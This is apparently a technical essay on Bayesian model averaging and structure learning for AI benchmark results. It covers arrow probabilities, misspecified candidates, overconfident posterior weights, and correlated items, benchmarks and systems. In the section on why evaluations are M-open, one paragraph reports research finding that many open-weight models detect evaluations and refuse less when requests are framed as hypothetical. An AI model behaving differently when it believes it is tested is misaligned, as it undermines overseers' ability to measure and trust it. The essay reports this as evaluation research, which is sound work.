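If the listed graphs hold a share Δ of the total posterior weight, and an arrow has probability p within the list, its true probability lies between Δp and Δp + 1 − Δ. For a ten-variable data set on tic-tac-toe positions, the best 1,000 graphs held 76% of the weight, so an arrow with a probability of 90% in that list would have a true probability between 68% and 92%. But for a 17-variable data set on 101 zoo animals, the best 100 graphs held only about a hundred-millionth of the weight, so the bounds for any arrow run from almost 0% to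 almost 100%. The best graph there was only 1.5 times as probable as the hundredth, so the list left out graphs about as probable as those it included.

Liao, Sharma and colleagues (2020), in *Learning All Credible Bayesian Network Structures for Model Averaging*, collect every graph whose score is within a chosen factor of the best, so they don't have to choose k in advance. This resembles Occam's window but keeps complex graphs even when a simpler version scores better. For the zoo data, 49 graphs were within a factor of 3 of the best by BIC, 1,111 within a factor of 20, and 21,683 within a factor of 150. With a different score, based on explicit priors for the parameters, 29,073 graphs were within a factor of 20 instead of 1,111.

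More data usually shrink the list. For data generated from a known network of 20 variables, the average number of graphs within a factor of 20 fell from over 62,000 with 50 observations to 122 with 1,000. But for a network of 32 variables, the number rose from about 4,100 with 50 observations to 22,800 with 500, then fell to 8,600 with 1,000.

When even the near-tied graphs are too many to list, an analyst can sample them with a random walk, or Markov chain. The simplest version adds, removes or reverses one arrow at a time. It can get stuck, because changing one arrow in a good graph often gives a far lower score.

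Friedman and Koller's alternative is to sample orders of the variables. Once the order is fixed, each variable can take its causes from the variables before it, independently of the choices for the others. The total score of all graphs that fit the order is then a product of sums:

P(D | order) ∝ Π_i Σ_U score(i, U)

The sum runs over the possible sets of causes, U, for variable i, and each score includes the prior. One order of ten variables allows 2⁴⁵ graphs, or about 35 trillion, but the formula requires only 1,023 scores.

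Sampling orders introduces a bias because it counts a graph once for every order the graph fits. With four abilities, a graph in which one general ability drives the other three fits six orders, while a chain of all four fits only one. If each order gives equal prior probability to every graph that fits it, the general-ability graph starts with six times the prior probability of the chain. Kuipers and colleagues remove this bias by sampling ordered groups of variables, defined so that each graph belongs to exactly one ordered grouping.

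### Results on known networks

Researchers can check arrow probabilities on simulated data because they know which graph generated it. Friedman and Koller used Alarm, a standard test network with 37 variables. With 500 observations, their order sampler settled within 10,000 steps, while different runs of a sampler that changes one arrow at a time were still in very different regions after 500,000. Some connections had a probability near 1 in one of these runs and near 0 in another.

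Friedman and Koller also used 1,000 observations to test whether the order sampler could identify pairs of variables that were directly connected or shared an effect. When they accepted only pairs with a probability above 0.4, they made no false identifications but missed some true pairs. The order sampler did better than its rivals in most comparisons. The exception was finding causal routes of any length from only 100 observations.

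A 15-variable test by Tian and colleagues suggests that averaging over a short list of graphs can be enough. With 5,000 observations, averaging over the best 100 graphs recovered the arrows almost as well as averaging over all graphs, even though those 100 held only 0.0003% of the posterior weight. A competing sampler did no better in any of its ten runs. But this success depends on the listed graphs having much the same arrows as the other probable graphs, which an analyst can't assume for new data.

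The highest-scoring graph can also have much more support than the true one. Suter, Kuipers and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian structure learning and sampling of Bayesian networks*, generated 100 observations of 100 variables and searched for the best graph. The graph they found contained nearly all the true connections but also false ones. Its log score was 44 points higher than the true graph's, which implies odds of about 10¹⁹ to one in favor of the wrong graph.

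Suter and colleagues recommend keeping only the arrows whose averaged probability exceeds a threshold. In simulations, this gave fewer false arrows than the single best graph. They also advise comparing the arrow probabilities from at least two runs with random starting points.

These tests support averaging when the variables are measured and the true graph is among the candidates. Neither condition is secure for AI abilities.

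### What averaging cannot repair

Two different graphs can fit equally well whatever the scores are. According to Kuipers and colleagues, two graphs are equivalent if they connect the same pairs of variables and have the same "v-structures", places where arrows from two unconnected variables point to the same third variable. The first three graphs in the invented example are equivalent, and each implies that reasoning and mathematics are correlated overall but independent among systems with the same level of instruction following.

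The arrow from instructions to mathematics has a 65% probability because two of the three equivalent graphs contain it, not because the scores favor that direction. More scores of the same kind could rule out the fully connected graphs, but the probability would only approach two-thirds, however many were added. An analyst should report that the connection is well supported but its direction is unknown.

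Jin and colleagues can choose a causal direction because their method makes stronger assumptions. If the relations were linear and the random influences were normally distributed, all six orders of three fully connected abilities would fit one group's scores equally well. Their method instead assumes that the random influences are not normally distributed and that the abilities relate to the benchmarks in the same way in every group. If those assumptions fail, the direction may be wrong no matter how large the leaderboard is.

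Unmeasured common causes are a harder problem. Suppose the quality of the fine-tuning data has a correlation of 0.7 with both instruction following and mathematics, and neither ability affects the other. The two abilities will then have a correlation of 0.49. If data quality isn't in the graph, every candidate that fits must include arrows between abilities to account for this correlation, and averaging will make a false connection look nearly certain. Separating the groups by base system removes the base system as a common cause, but not data quality. The correlation of 0.39 remaining in the Llama-3-8B group is the sort of pattern such a cause would produce.

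*SkillEval* (2026) links two skills if the odds of mastering one are more than ten times as high among AI systems that have mastered the other. It rightly doesn't interpret these links as causal, and attributes them to a likely mixture of skill difficulty and shared training data.

Averaging can't correct an invalid benchmark, because every graph uses the same scores. For example, a system might solve 40% of a set of mathematics problems but score only 20% because it puts only half of its correct answers in the format that the automatic grader accepts. If training fixes the format, its score doubles while its mathematical ability stays the same. Jin and colleagues similarly point out that gains on MATH may come partly from better instruction following. Their arrow from instruction following to mathematics could then be real for MATH scores but not for mathematical reasoning.

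### Why interventions settle more than scores

An intervention changes one variable from outside, so its usual causes no longer determine it. Graphs that fit the same scores can then make different predictions:

| Explanation of the correlation | Train instruction following: does mathematics change? | Train mathematics: does instruction following change? |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions → mathematics | Yes | No |
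| Mathematics → instructions | No | Yes |
| Common cause only | No | No |

In the invented example, the arrow from instructions to mathematics had a probability of 65%. Suppose training on instructions would produce a clear gain in mathematics with probability 80% if the arrow exists and 10% if it doesn't. Observing a gain would raise the arrow's probability to 94%, and observing none would lower it to 29%. One experiment could therefore do more to settle the arrow's direction than any number of extra leaderboard entries.

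Averaging can help choose the experiment, since the most useful intervention is one for which the leading graphs predict different effects. *Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape* (2026) uses a similar strategy for causal problems in general. It asks a language model only factual questions about the effects of interventions, not which graph is correct, and it chooses questions to which the competing graphs imply different answers.

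Training must change one AI ability without changing the others. Jin and colleagues came fairly close with instruction training, which moved BBH scores by no more than 3 points. Mathematics is harder to isolate, because training on it often makes a system forget other skills. Training on BBH barely improved even the BBH score, so the researchers could not test the arrows that start from general reasoning.

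An easier intervention changes the prompt instead of the system. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026) divides a task into steps and puts the answer to one step into the prompt, to measure how much success on the whole task depends on that step. If supplying a correct reading of a chart makes a system's final answers much more accurate, poor chart reading was limiting its accuracy on that task. But only a training experiment can test whether training the system to read charts would improve its other abilities.

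## What do the weights mean when every candidate structure is wrong?

Posterior weights are based on the assumption that one of the candidates generated the data, which is almost always false for benchmark scores. The weights then show only which candidate fits better than the others, and they can greatly exaggerate the difference. Two structures can be equally good while one gets nearly all the weight, and a new set of test items may shift that weight to the other.

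### M-closed, M-complete and M-open

Statisticians distinguish three situations, with terms from Bernardo and Smith's 1994 textbook. A problem is M-closed if one of the candidates generated the data, though the analyst doesn't know which. It is M-complete if the analyst can conceive of the true process but can't include it among the candidates, perhaps because it is too complex. It is M-open if none of the candidates is true and nobody can write down the true process. *Frequentist Oracle Properties of Bayesian Stacking Estimators* (2024) notes that usage varies. For example, *A Bayes interpretation of stacking for M-complete and M-open settings* (Le and Clarke, 2016) reserves "M-open" for problems where nobody can even conceive of a true process.

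*Bayesian model selection in the M-open setting* (2020) lists both MAP selection and BMA as methods for M-closed problems, where one of the candidates is true. Switching from averaging to the most probable candidate therefore doesn't solve the problem that every candidate is wrong.

A prior probability is also hard to interpret when the analyst knows the structure is false. *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017) calls this the main objection to using BMA in M-open problems. Le and Clarke suggest treating the prior as a "pseudo-belief", meaning how much the analyst would rely on the structure for prediction before seeing any data. This interpretation is reasonable, but it changes what the results mean. If BMA gives a 77% probability that one AI system is ahead of another, the 77% is no longer literally the chance that it is ahead.

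### Why evaluations are normally M-open

Item response curves usually assume that a more able AI system is more likely to succeed on every item. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, found clear violations in the results of 1,348 systems on 5,761 items from BIG-Bench Hard. In one of its tasks, Web of Lies, the correct answer is "Yes" for 122 items and "No" for 128. One system, BgGPT, got every "Yes" item right and every "No" item wrong, while another, Hebrew-Gemma, did the reverse. Their totals are almost equal, so a curve with one ability per system would predict similar results for both on every item.

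An analyst can add a term for each system's tendency to do well on items with a particular answer. Luo and colleagues did this for 100 of the systems, with separate terms for each task. They then gave every system and item a position on a map, so that a system does better on items close to it. Adding the map improved predictions of held-out results in all ten of their tests, so the structure without it had also missed something. There is no reason to think that the map captures everything else.

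Faulty items depart from the usual curve in another way. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) tested 114 systems on seven benchmarks. On 874 of the 19,164 items they fitted, stronger systems appeared more likely than weaker ones to be marked wrong. An AI-based check classed 81% of those items as mislabeled or lacking a single best answer. Some of the errors came from older datasets that the benchmarks had reused.

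AI systems may also behave differently when they detect a test. Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) found in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* that 24 of 37 open-weight systems could detect evaluations better than chance. Outright refusals fell by 5.8 percentage points when a request was framed as hypothetical. A structure with only ability and difficulty has no term for either effect.

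An AI system is a program that its developer can run, so for one system and a fixed set of items, the true process is arguably known. Even then, the problem is M-complete at best, because the program can't serve as one of the candidate curves. Most claims based on benchmarks concern future systems or tasks outside the benchmark, and nobody can write down the process that will produce those results. Only narrow questions come close to being M-closed, such as which of two known versions of a system produced a set of answers.

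### A fair coin and two wrong candidates

Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, use a coin to show what happens to the weights. The coin is fair, but one candidate gives heads a probability of 0.2 and the other gives it 0.8. The two are equally wrong and start with equal weights. Each head multiplies the odds in favor of 0.8 by four, and each tail divides them by four, so

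log odds for 0.8 = (heads − tails) × ln 4

A weight above 95% requires odds above 19 to 1, and after 1,000 tosses a lead of four heads or four tails is enough to produce them. Both candidates keep at least 5% of the weight only if there are 499, 500 or 501 heads, which happens about 8% of the time. In the other 92% of data sets, one candidate gets more than 95% of the weight.

| Tosses | Data sets that give one candidate more than 95% of the weight |
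|---|---|
| 20 | 50% |
| 100 | 76% |
| 1,000 | 92% |
| 10,000 | 98% |

The odds also become enormous. A result of 516 heads and 484 tails is unremarkable for a fair coin, but it favors 0.8 by about 2 × 10^19 to one. If two analysts each toss the coin 1,000 times, there is a 43% chance that each will put more than 95% of the weight on a different candidate.

Before the first toss, BMA gives heads a probability of 0.5, which is correct. After 1,000 tosses, it usually gives a probability close to the 0.2 or 0.8 that MAP selection gives, so the data have made the forecast worse. More tosses don't help, because one model's lead over the other wanders at random. The lead occasionally returns to zero and changes sides, but most of the time one model has nearly all the weight.

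### Evolutionary trees

Yang and Zhu (2018), in *The good, the bad, and the ugly*, studied this problem because biologists kept getting suspiciously high probabilities for evolutionary trees. The first Bayesian analysis of this kind gave one tree of the great apes a probability of 0.9999 from only 739 DNA positions. Each candidate structure in such an analysis combines a tree with assumptions about how DNA changes over time.

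In one simulation, Yang and Zhu had four species split from a common ancestor at the same moment. All three candidate trees were wrong because they had the species splitting in stages. The simulated DNA also changed faster at some positions than at others, but the analysis assumed a single rate. Yang and Zhu predicted from theory that in very large data sets one tree would get almost all the weight, and that each tree would be the favored one a third of the time, and their simulations matched this prediction.

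They then made one of the three trees correct but kept the false assumption about rates, and generated 1,000 data sets of each size:

| DNA positions | Correct tree gets less than 1% | A wrong tree gets more than 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 8.3% | 3.8% |
| 10,000 | 25.0% | 16.6% |
| 100,000 | 10.2% | 9.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 0% | 0% |

With enough data, the method favors the correct tree, but strong support for a wrong tree is four times as common with 10,000 positions as with 1,000. Yang and Zhu write that the method becomes "overconfident before it becomes reliable".

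This happens when the candidates are equally or almost equally wrong, err in opposing directions, and still make different predictions after each has been fitted as well as possible. If a coin is fair and two candidates put the probability of heads at 0.42 and 0.6, the first is closer to the truth, but after 1,000 tosses the second gets more than 99% of the weight in 14.8% of data sets. If the candidates are instead 0.4 and 0.42, both too low, the closer one reliably gets most of the weight.

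The weights can also be unstable when the fitted candidates make the same predictions, but this matters less. Suppose two AI systems are equally able, and the candidates are "A is better" and "B is better". In Yang and Zhu's closest example to this, each candidate's weight varies between data sets like a random number between 0 and 1, however large the data sets are. An analyst can still see that the estimated gap is close to zero under both candidates.

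### How to detect overconfident weights

*When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?* (Oelrich, Ding and colleagues, 2020) found the same problem in two published studies. One compared nine versions of a widely used model of the economy and gave one of them a probability of 0.99. Oelrich and colleagues recomputed the probabilities on 1,000 bootstrap data sets, each made by drawing repeatedly from the original data. In 35% of these data sets, one version got a probability above 0.99, but which version it was varied among five of the nine.

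The other study used brain scans to find out which of three regions first receives the sound of speech. When Oelrich and colleagues reanalyzed data from 25 subjects, one region had a probability of 1.00. They also drew 10,000 new sets of subjects from the same data, and a non-negligible share of those sets conclusively supported another region.

They also worked out what makes the odds unstable in linear regression. For two structures that assume the same known amount of noise,

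variance of the log odds = r × d + r² × c / 2

Here d is the sum of the squared differences between the structures' best predictions, divided by the assumed noise variance, c is the amount of flexibility the structures don't share, and r is the true noise variance divided by the assumed one. Suppose c is 4, r is 1, and the predictions differ by a fifth of the noise's standard deviation on each of 1,000 scores, which makes d 40. The log odds then have a standard deviation of about 6.5. If the two structures are equally good and equally complex, odds of several hundred to one in either direction are not unusual. With 10,000 scores the standard deviation is 20, and odds of hundreds of millions to one are common.

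Choosing a few very different candidate structures seems to represent uncertainty well, but the formula implies that large differences between them make overconfident weights more likely.

The bootstrap works for evaluations too. The analyst draws a new set of test items from the existing ones, refits every structure, recomputes the weights and repeats this many times. For the coin that landed heads 516 times, about 82% of bootstrap data sets would put more than 95% of the weight on 0.8, and about 13% would put that much on 0.2. These percentages are far more informative than odds of 2 × 10^19 to one. Related items need to be resampled together because they don't provide independent evidence.

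### More test items can make the weights worse

Benchmarks can easily be large enough to cause the trouble that Yang and Zhu found. Suppose two success curves typically differ by about five percentage points in the chance of success they give an item. Both are wrong, but one is slightly better, with an average advantage of 0.001 in log score per item. The advantage on any single item varies around that average with a standard deviation of 0.1. If the items are independent and the curves start with equal weights, a normal approximation gives:

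| Test items | Better curve gets more than 95% | Worse curve gets more than 95% | Neither does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.2% | 0.1% | 99.7% |
| 1,000 | 27% | 11% | 62% |
| 3,000 | 50% | 14% | 36% |
| 10,000 | 76% | 10% | 14% |
| 100,000 | 99.9% | 0.1% | Below 0.1% |

With 100 items, the weights correctly show a near-tie, but with 3,000 items, about one data set in seven strongly supports the worse curve. If the better curve were exactly true and the two still differed by five points, its average advantage would be about 0.005 per item. At any sample size, fewer than 1% of data sets would then give the worse curve more than 95% of the weight. The weights are trustworthy in the M-closed case because a true structure's advantage has to be large compared with the noise, whereas a structure that is only less wrong than its rival may have a much smaller advantage.

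Two models can therefore be nearly equal in quality and still get very different weights. Ho and colleagues' sigmoid and straight line may be an example, since they predicted about equally well despite very lopsided BIC odds. An analyst who looked only at the weights would have concluded there was no uncertainty about the curve.

More data usually reduce the influence of the prior, but Jewson (2026) points out in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* that they generally don't correct a wrong structure. The uncertainty estimates within a wrong structure are also unreliable, since its 95% interval may not contain even its own best-fitting parameter value 95% of the time. Stacking, bagged posteriors (Huggins and Miller, 2023) and the approach in *Predictively Oriented Posteriors* (2025) are meant to keep the weights from concentrating without good reason.

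### What averaging still offers

When one candidate is clearly closer to the truth than the others, meaning that it has a better expected log score, it usually gets most of the weight. If the coin landed heads 60% of the time, a candidate that put the probability of heads at 0.8 would be closer than one that put it at 0.2. Grünwald and van Ommen calculate that the 0.2 candidate would still be level or ahead in about 10% of data sets after 50 tosses, but almost never after 1,000. The better candidate would then have most of the weight, but its forecast of 80% heads would still be poor.

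BMA also has a guarantee that doesn't require any candidate to be true. The probability it gives to the whole data set is the average of the candidates' probabilities, weighted by their priors. With K candidates and equal priors, this is at least 1/K of the probability under the best one. So if BMA forecasts the results one at a time, its total log score is at most ln K below the best candidate's. For the two-candidate coin, that is a loss of at most 0.7 points, in a total of roughly −900 over 1,000 tosses. But a forecast of 50% on every toss would score −693, so BMA can score close to the best candidate and still forecast poorly.

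*Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* quotes Edward George's argument that BMA should predict better than a single selected model even when every candidate is wrong, because mixtures can approximate processes that no candidate describes. This is plausible while the weights are spread across several candidates, but the benefit of mixing disappears once they concentrate on one candidate.

*Bayes' Power for Explaining In-Context Learning Generalizations* (2024) illustrates this with a fair coin and two candidate probabilities, 0.3 and 0.6. With equal weights, the averaged forecast starts at 0.45. It comes close to 0.5 after a few tosses but then moves toward 0.6, the closer candidate. Permanently keeping a third of the weight on 0.3 would give the best forecast, 0.5.

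### The closest structure may be wrong for the question

The likelihood counts every result, while the analyst may care about only some of them. Suppose a suite has 900 short tasks and 100 long ones. Curve 1 has a log score 0.01 higher per short task, and curve 2 has a log score 0.05 higher per long task. The totals favor curve 1 by 9 − 5 = 4 points, which gives it 98% of the weight, but curve 2 is the better guide to how AI systems will do on long tasks. METR's time horizons had a similar problem with failures on very short tasks.

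Grünwald and van Ommen found a sharper conflict in a simulated regression. Half of their data points were noisy and half lay exactly on the true line, but every candidate assumed the same amount of noise everywhere. The best candidate was simple, and its average predictions were exactly right. BMA nevertheless put most of its weight on much more complex candidates. Until it had about 100 data points, its squared error was about three times the best candidate's, but its log score was better than any single candidate's. The complex candidates were very precise about the noiseless points, which improved the log score more than their errors elsewhere worsened it.

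When Grünwald and van Ommen made the noise uniform, ordinary BMA performed very well. Their example is extreme, and they say it isn't known how often real data behave this way. Benchmark averages have uneven noise, since scores near 0% or 100% vary less than scores near 50%. A structure that assumes constant noise could have a similar problem, especially if it has many parameters.

For rankings, the right target also depends on how people will use the AI systems. Luo and colleagues tested 17 systems on multiple-choice questions and scored them both by the probability they gave to the option labels, such as "A" or "B", and by the probability they gave to the text of the options. The two rankings correlated at 0.98. When the researchers added terms for each system's tendency to do well on items with particular labels, and left those terms out of the final scores, the correlation with the text-based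 ranking fell to 0.88. This shows that describing the scores in more detail doesn't necessarily bring a ranking closer to the one an analyst wants, although neither ranking is the true one.

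## What happens when benchmarks, test items and AI systems are not independent?

The posterior weights become too extreme and can favor a different structure. This happens because a likelihood that multiplies the probabilities of individual results counts each one as new evidence, even when the results largely repeat each other. Results can repeat each other in this way if they come from the same question template, from repeated attempts at one item, or from two AI systems built on the same base.

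### Why copies distort weights more than averages

The log marginal likelihood of a structure is a sum with one term per observation:

log p(D | S) = Σ_i log p(x_i | x_1, …, x_(i−1), S)

Suppose two structures have equal prior probabilities and no free parameters, and one benchmark favors the first structure by 1.0 log unit. The odds for the first structure are 2.7 to 1, so its weight is 73%. If a score table lists that benchmark four times and the analyst counts the copies as independent, the lead grows to 4.0 log units, the odds to 55 to 1 and the weight to 98%. The average of the four identical scores is still correct, but its standard error is too small by a factor of two.

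Copies can also change which structure ranks first. AI systems A and B solved 12 and 15 of 20 tasks, which gave a weight of 64% to a shared success rate and 36% to separate rates. If the analyst enters each of these results four times, the systems appear to have solved 48 and 60 of 80 tasks. Their success rates are still 60% and 75%, but the weight on a shared rate falls to 42% and the weight on separate rates rises to 58%. MAP selection therefore switches to separate rates, and the BMA probability that B is more able rises from 30% to 57%.

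Exact copies are rare, but their absence is not enough to make the likelihood valid. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) explains that multiplying the probabilities is justified only if the results are independent given the system's ability. Results can fail to meet this condition even when the AI system remembers nothing between questions, for instance if two questions depend on the same obscure fact.

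### Test items from the same source

Ailem, Marazopoulou and colleagues (2024) found early evidence of the problem in *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks*. They compared real results on four benchmarks with shuffled results that kept each system's total score, and found that success on different prompts was more closely related in the real results. Reweighting the prompts to account for this moved some systems by up to five places in the rankings. In one benchmark, a test of logical relations between sentences, the related prompts tended to have similar reasons for failure, such as a system not adding up some numbers. Similar wording didn't explain the pattern.

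The correlation between results on items from the same group varies greatly between benchmarks. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured it by the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variance in results that comes from differences between groups of items. GSM-Symbolic creates math problems by putting different names and numbers into templates, and its correlation within templates was 0.74. A score based on 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points if the problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 points if they came from ten. With ten templates, the usual 95% interval contained the true score only 51% of the time. In SWE-bench Verified, which takes software tasks from 12 code repositories, the correlation within repositories was only about 0.03.

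Survey statisticians summarize the loss of information with the design effect. For groups of m items,

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

effective sample size = number of items / design effect

The table applies this to an invented lead of 5 log units. If the items were independent, that lead would give a structure a weight of 99.3% against one rival. The last row uses *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), an industrial maintenance benchmark with about 45 questions for each underlying rule.

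| Benchmark | Items per group | Correlation | Design effect | Weight after dividing the lead by the design effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 10 | 0.03 | 1.3 | 98% |
| GSM-Symbolic | 10 | 0.74 | 7.7 | 66% |
| DiagnosticIQ | 45 | 0.90 | 40 | 53% |

These weights are only rough, because they assume that the evidence about the structures is as strongly correlated within groups as the scores are.

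Related items also make it more likely that the wrong structure gets most of the weight. For the two wrong success curves whose log scores differ by an average of 0.001 per item, 1,000 independent items give the worse curve more than 95% of the weight in 11% of data sets. This rises to 33% if the items come in groups of ten and the differences in log score have a correlation of 0.74 within groups.

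### Repeated attempts at the same item

Testers often run an AI system several times on each item. If the attempts were independent and succeeded at the rate the curve predicts, the number of successes would follow a binomial distribution. Buran and Čadek, in *Benchmarks as Random Variables*, found more variation than that on AIME 2025, a math competition, and on Toolathlon, a test of tool use. They used a beta-binomial distribution instead, in which each pairing of system and item has its own success rate, scattered around the predicted one. The ranking of the systems barely changed, but standard methods had substantially underestimated the uncertainty.

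This extra variation can decide which curve wins. Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues (2026), in *HoF-Bench*, gave ten AI systems four attempts at finding each of 95 known security flaws, with and without extra context. They compared the one-parameter and two-parameter item response curves by ELPD-LOO, where a higher score is better:

| | One-parameter curve | Two-parameter curve |
|---|---|---|
| Independent attempts (binomial) | −1,924.1 | −1,879.5 |
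| Related attempts (beta-binomial) | −1,769.1 | −1,774.7 |

If the analysis treats the attempts as independent, the two-parameter curve leads by 44.6 points. A lead that large in log marginal likelihood would mean odds of more than 10^19 to one. If the analysis allows the attempts to be related, the one-parameter curve leads by 5.6 points with a standard error of 6.3, so the two are nearly tied. In the first analysis, the extra parameters were probably fitting variation between attempts that was unrelated to how well each flaw separates stronger systems from weaker ones.

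The formula for the effective sample size also shows why more attempts are a poor substitute for more items. If the correlation between attempts is 0.5, ten attempts carry as much information as 1.8 independent ones, and no number of attempts can carry more than two independent ones would. Extra attempts make the estimated success rate for that system on that item more precise, but they add little information about the shape of the curve across items.

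### Overlapping benchmarks

Lin and Lin (2026), in *Balance of Benchmarks*, studied overlap in the scores that developers had published for 354 configurations of AI systems on 148 benchmarks. Only 10.3% of the configuration-benchmark pairs had a score. They took eight benchmarks in turn, added four copies of each, and refitted the ranking. When every listing had equal weight, configurations moved 1.95 places on average. Their method, which gives less weight to a benchmark if its written description resembles many others, reduced this to 0.63 places, though one configuration still moved 44 places.

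The advantage disappeared when only a quarter of the configurations scored on the original benchmark were also scored on the copies. The average movement was then 0.76 places with the new weights and 0.68 with equal weights. With an original and four copies, each listing gets a fifth of the weight, so the benchmark has only a fifth of its full influence on a system's ranking when the developer reports the original alone. Lin and Lin solved this by calculating the weights separately for each configuration, using only the benchmarks with a published score for that configuration, which reduced the average movement to 0.15 places.

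An analyst could use similar weights in a likelihood by raising each benchmark's contribution to a power. For the four identical benchmarks, using a power of one quarter for each would return the lead to 1.0 log unit and the weight to 73%. But Lin and Lin tested rankings, not posterior weights, and two benchmarks with similar descriptions may provide different evidence. For example, a second math benchmark with new questions adds information that a copy doesn't. This may be why the description-based weights predicted held-out benchmarks no better than equal weights.

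### AI systems with shared origins

AI systems can also make the same mistakes as one another. Kim, Garg and colleagues tested 71 systems on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). When two systems were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. For two related versions of Llama, the figure was 97%. In a larger set of 349 systems, agreement was higher between systems from the same company or with the same architecture. More accurate systems also agreed more, even if they came from different companies.

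Some of this agreement is consistent with the assumptions of item response theory. The difficulty parameter already allows for questions that nearly every system gets wrong, and a tempting wrong option can attract unrelated systems. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) therefore used other systems' answers to estimate how much agreement to expect on each question, and analyzed only the excess. They also measured how differently 38 systems wrote their answers to unrelated prompts, by testing how well a compression program could shorten two systems' answers together. Pairs that wrote more differently shared fewer wrong answers on all ten families of benchmarks, though the association was modest.

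Related systems also show similarities in their fitted abilities. In *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026), systems with similar average results fall into separate bands, one made up mostly of systems derived from Mistral. A statistical model with one ability per system and no term for family can't explain why related systems do well on the same items.

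Shared origins matter most for questions about the number of abilities, because the evidence comes from correlations across systems. If 134 related systems carried only as much information as 35 independent ones, the 95% interval for a measured correlation of 0.5 would widen from 0.36–0.62 to 0.20–0.71. The thousands of fine-tuned systems on a public leaderboard may likewise carry only as much information as a far smaller number of independent ones.

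### Scores that developers don't publish

*GardenBench* (2026) notes that developers often publish their own evaluations selectively. A missing score may therefore be informative. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) examines a related practice on Chatbot Arena, which ranks systems by human preferences. Developers could test several private variants of a system there and withdraw some of the scores. If a developer tests ten equally good variants and the random error in each score has a standard deviation of 2 points, the best score will be about 3 points too high on average.

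To account for the gaps, the likelihood would have to include the probability of the pattern of reporting:

p(published scores, gaps | S) = ∫ p(published, missing | S) p(gaps | published, missing) d(missing)

If the decision to publish doesn't depend on the missing scores once the published ones are known, the second factor is the same for every structure and cancels out of the weights, so the standard likelihood is adequate. But if developers leave out scores because they are low, the factor doesn't cancel.

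An invented example shows how this can favor the wrong structure. Scores vary around their true averages with a standard deviation of 15 points, and developers publish only scores above 40:

| AI systems | True average score | Share of scores published | Average published score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 20 | 9% | 47 |
| Medium | 50 | 75% | 56 |
| Strong | 80 | Over 99% | 80 |

The published scores seem to level off just below 50 for weak systems, so a success curve with a high floor would fit them better than the true curve does. More published scores would only strengthen the case for the floor. Averaging over the candidate structures wouldn't help if they all ignored which scores get published.

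Economists use the Heckman selection model for this kind of problem. It fits one equation for the outcome and another for whether the outcome is observed. *Heckman-Corrected Epistemic Uncertainty* (Howe, 2026) applied it to published benchmark tables, but in 8 of 13 fits the estimated correlation between the two equations' errors went to its limit of plus or minus 1, a sign that the data couldn't determine it. The method works best with an instrument, a variable that affects whether a score is published but not the score itself. In Howe's simulations with strong selection, in regions where data were scarce, 90% intervals from one version of the method covered the true value 88.9% of the time with an instrument and 40.3% without one.

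Howe suggests page limits and benchmark release dates as possible instruments. Release dates seem doubtful if newer systems are also more able, because the date would then be related to the score. Running the missing tests is more reliable where outsiders have access to the systems. Lin and Lin instead base their weights only on existing scores, and they acknowledge that the process behind the missing scores remains unidentified.

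### Adding groups to the statistical model

The most direct remedy for related items is a hierarchical model, which adds a term for each template, repository or family of AI systems. The HiBayES framework does this for domains. Results from the same group share a term, so they are no longer treated as separate evidence in the likelihood. Linguists have the same problem with related languages, and in *Computational Typology* (2025), adding a term for each language family improved the log marginal likelihood by about 170.

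The analyst has to know or infer the groups. Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, grouped prompts by text similarity and averaged over the possible numbers of groups, with weights based on marginal likelihoods. In tests on four sets of attacks against two small language models, this method predicted held-out results better than treating every prompt as independent, by 20 to 450 points of log score. Assuming independence had overstated the number of independent prompts by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6.

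Their method gives every prompt in a group the same success rate, which is too strict for prompts that are similar but not equally hard. Grouping by text may also miss prompts that look different but that models fail on for the same reason, as in Ailem and colleagues' results.

A benchmark with few groups can't show how much groups differ. When Qiu estimated uncertainty by resampling whole repositories, the 95% intervals covered the true score 53% of the time with two repositories and never with one. Estimating the correlation from other AI systems' results and widening the standard intervals accordingly raised coverage to 94–95%. The same approach worked less well on GSM-Symbolic when a problem counted as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeded. With problems from ten templates, coverage was only 76%.

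### Discounting the evidence

A simpler remedy is to replace the number of observations in BIC's penalty for extra parameters with the effective sample size, as Shen and González (2021) do in *Bayesian Information Criterion for Linear Mixed-effects Models*. With 1,000 items in groups of ten and a within-group correlation of 0.74, the effective sample size is about 131, and the penalty falls from 6.9 points per parameter to 4.9.

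This correction helps only if the likelihood accounts for the groups, as in mixed-effects models. If the likelihood still treats all 1,000 items as independent, the complex structures keep their exaggerated advantage in fit and get a smaller penalty, so the correction makes the problem worse.

The right sample size also depends on the parameter. According to *The Effective Sample Size in Bayesian Information Criterion* (2022), simulations support using the number of groups for effects that differ between groups and the total number of observations for effects within them. A thousand variants of ten math templates provide little evidence about how success varies across kinds of problems, but they could provide a lot about whether larger numbers make a problem harder.

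Tempering discounts the likelihood itself by raising it to a power τ between 0 and 1:

w_k ∝ p(S_k) ∫ p(D | φ, S_k)^τ p(φ | S_k) dφ

For four exact copies, setting the power τ to one quarter recovers the correct weights. When items are related but not identical, a natural choice for τ is the effective sample size divided by the number of items, but *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calls a similar substitution a first-order heuristic and prefers a beta-binomial likelihood. A single power also discounts all the data equally, including any independent items.

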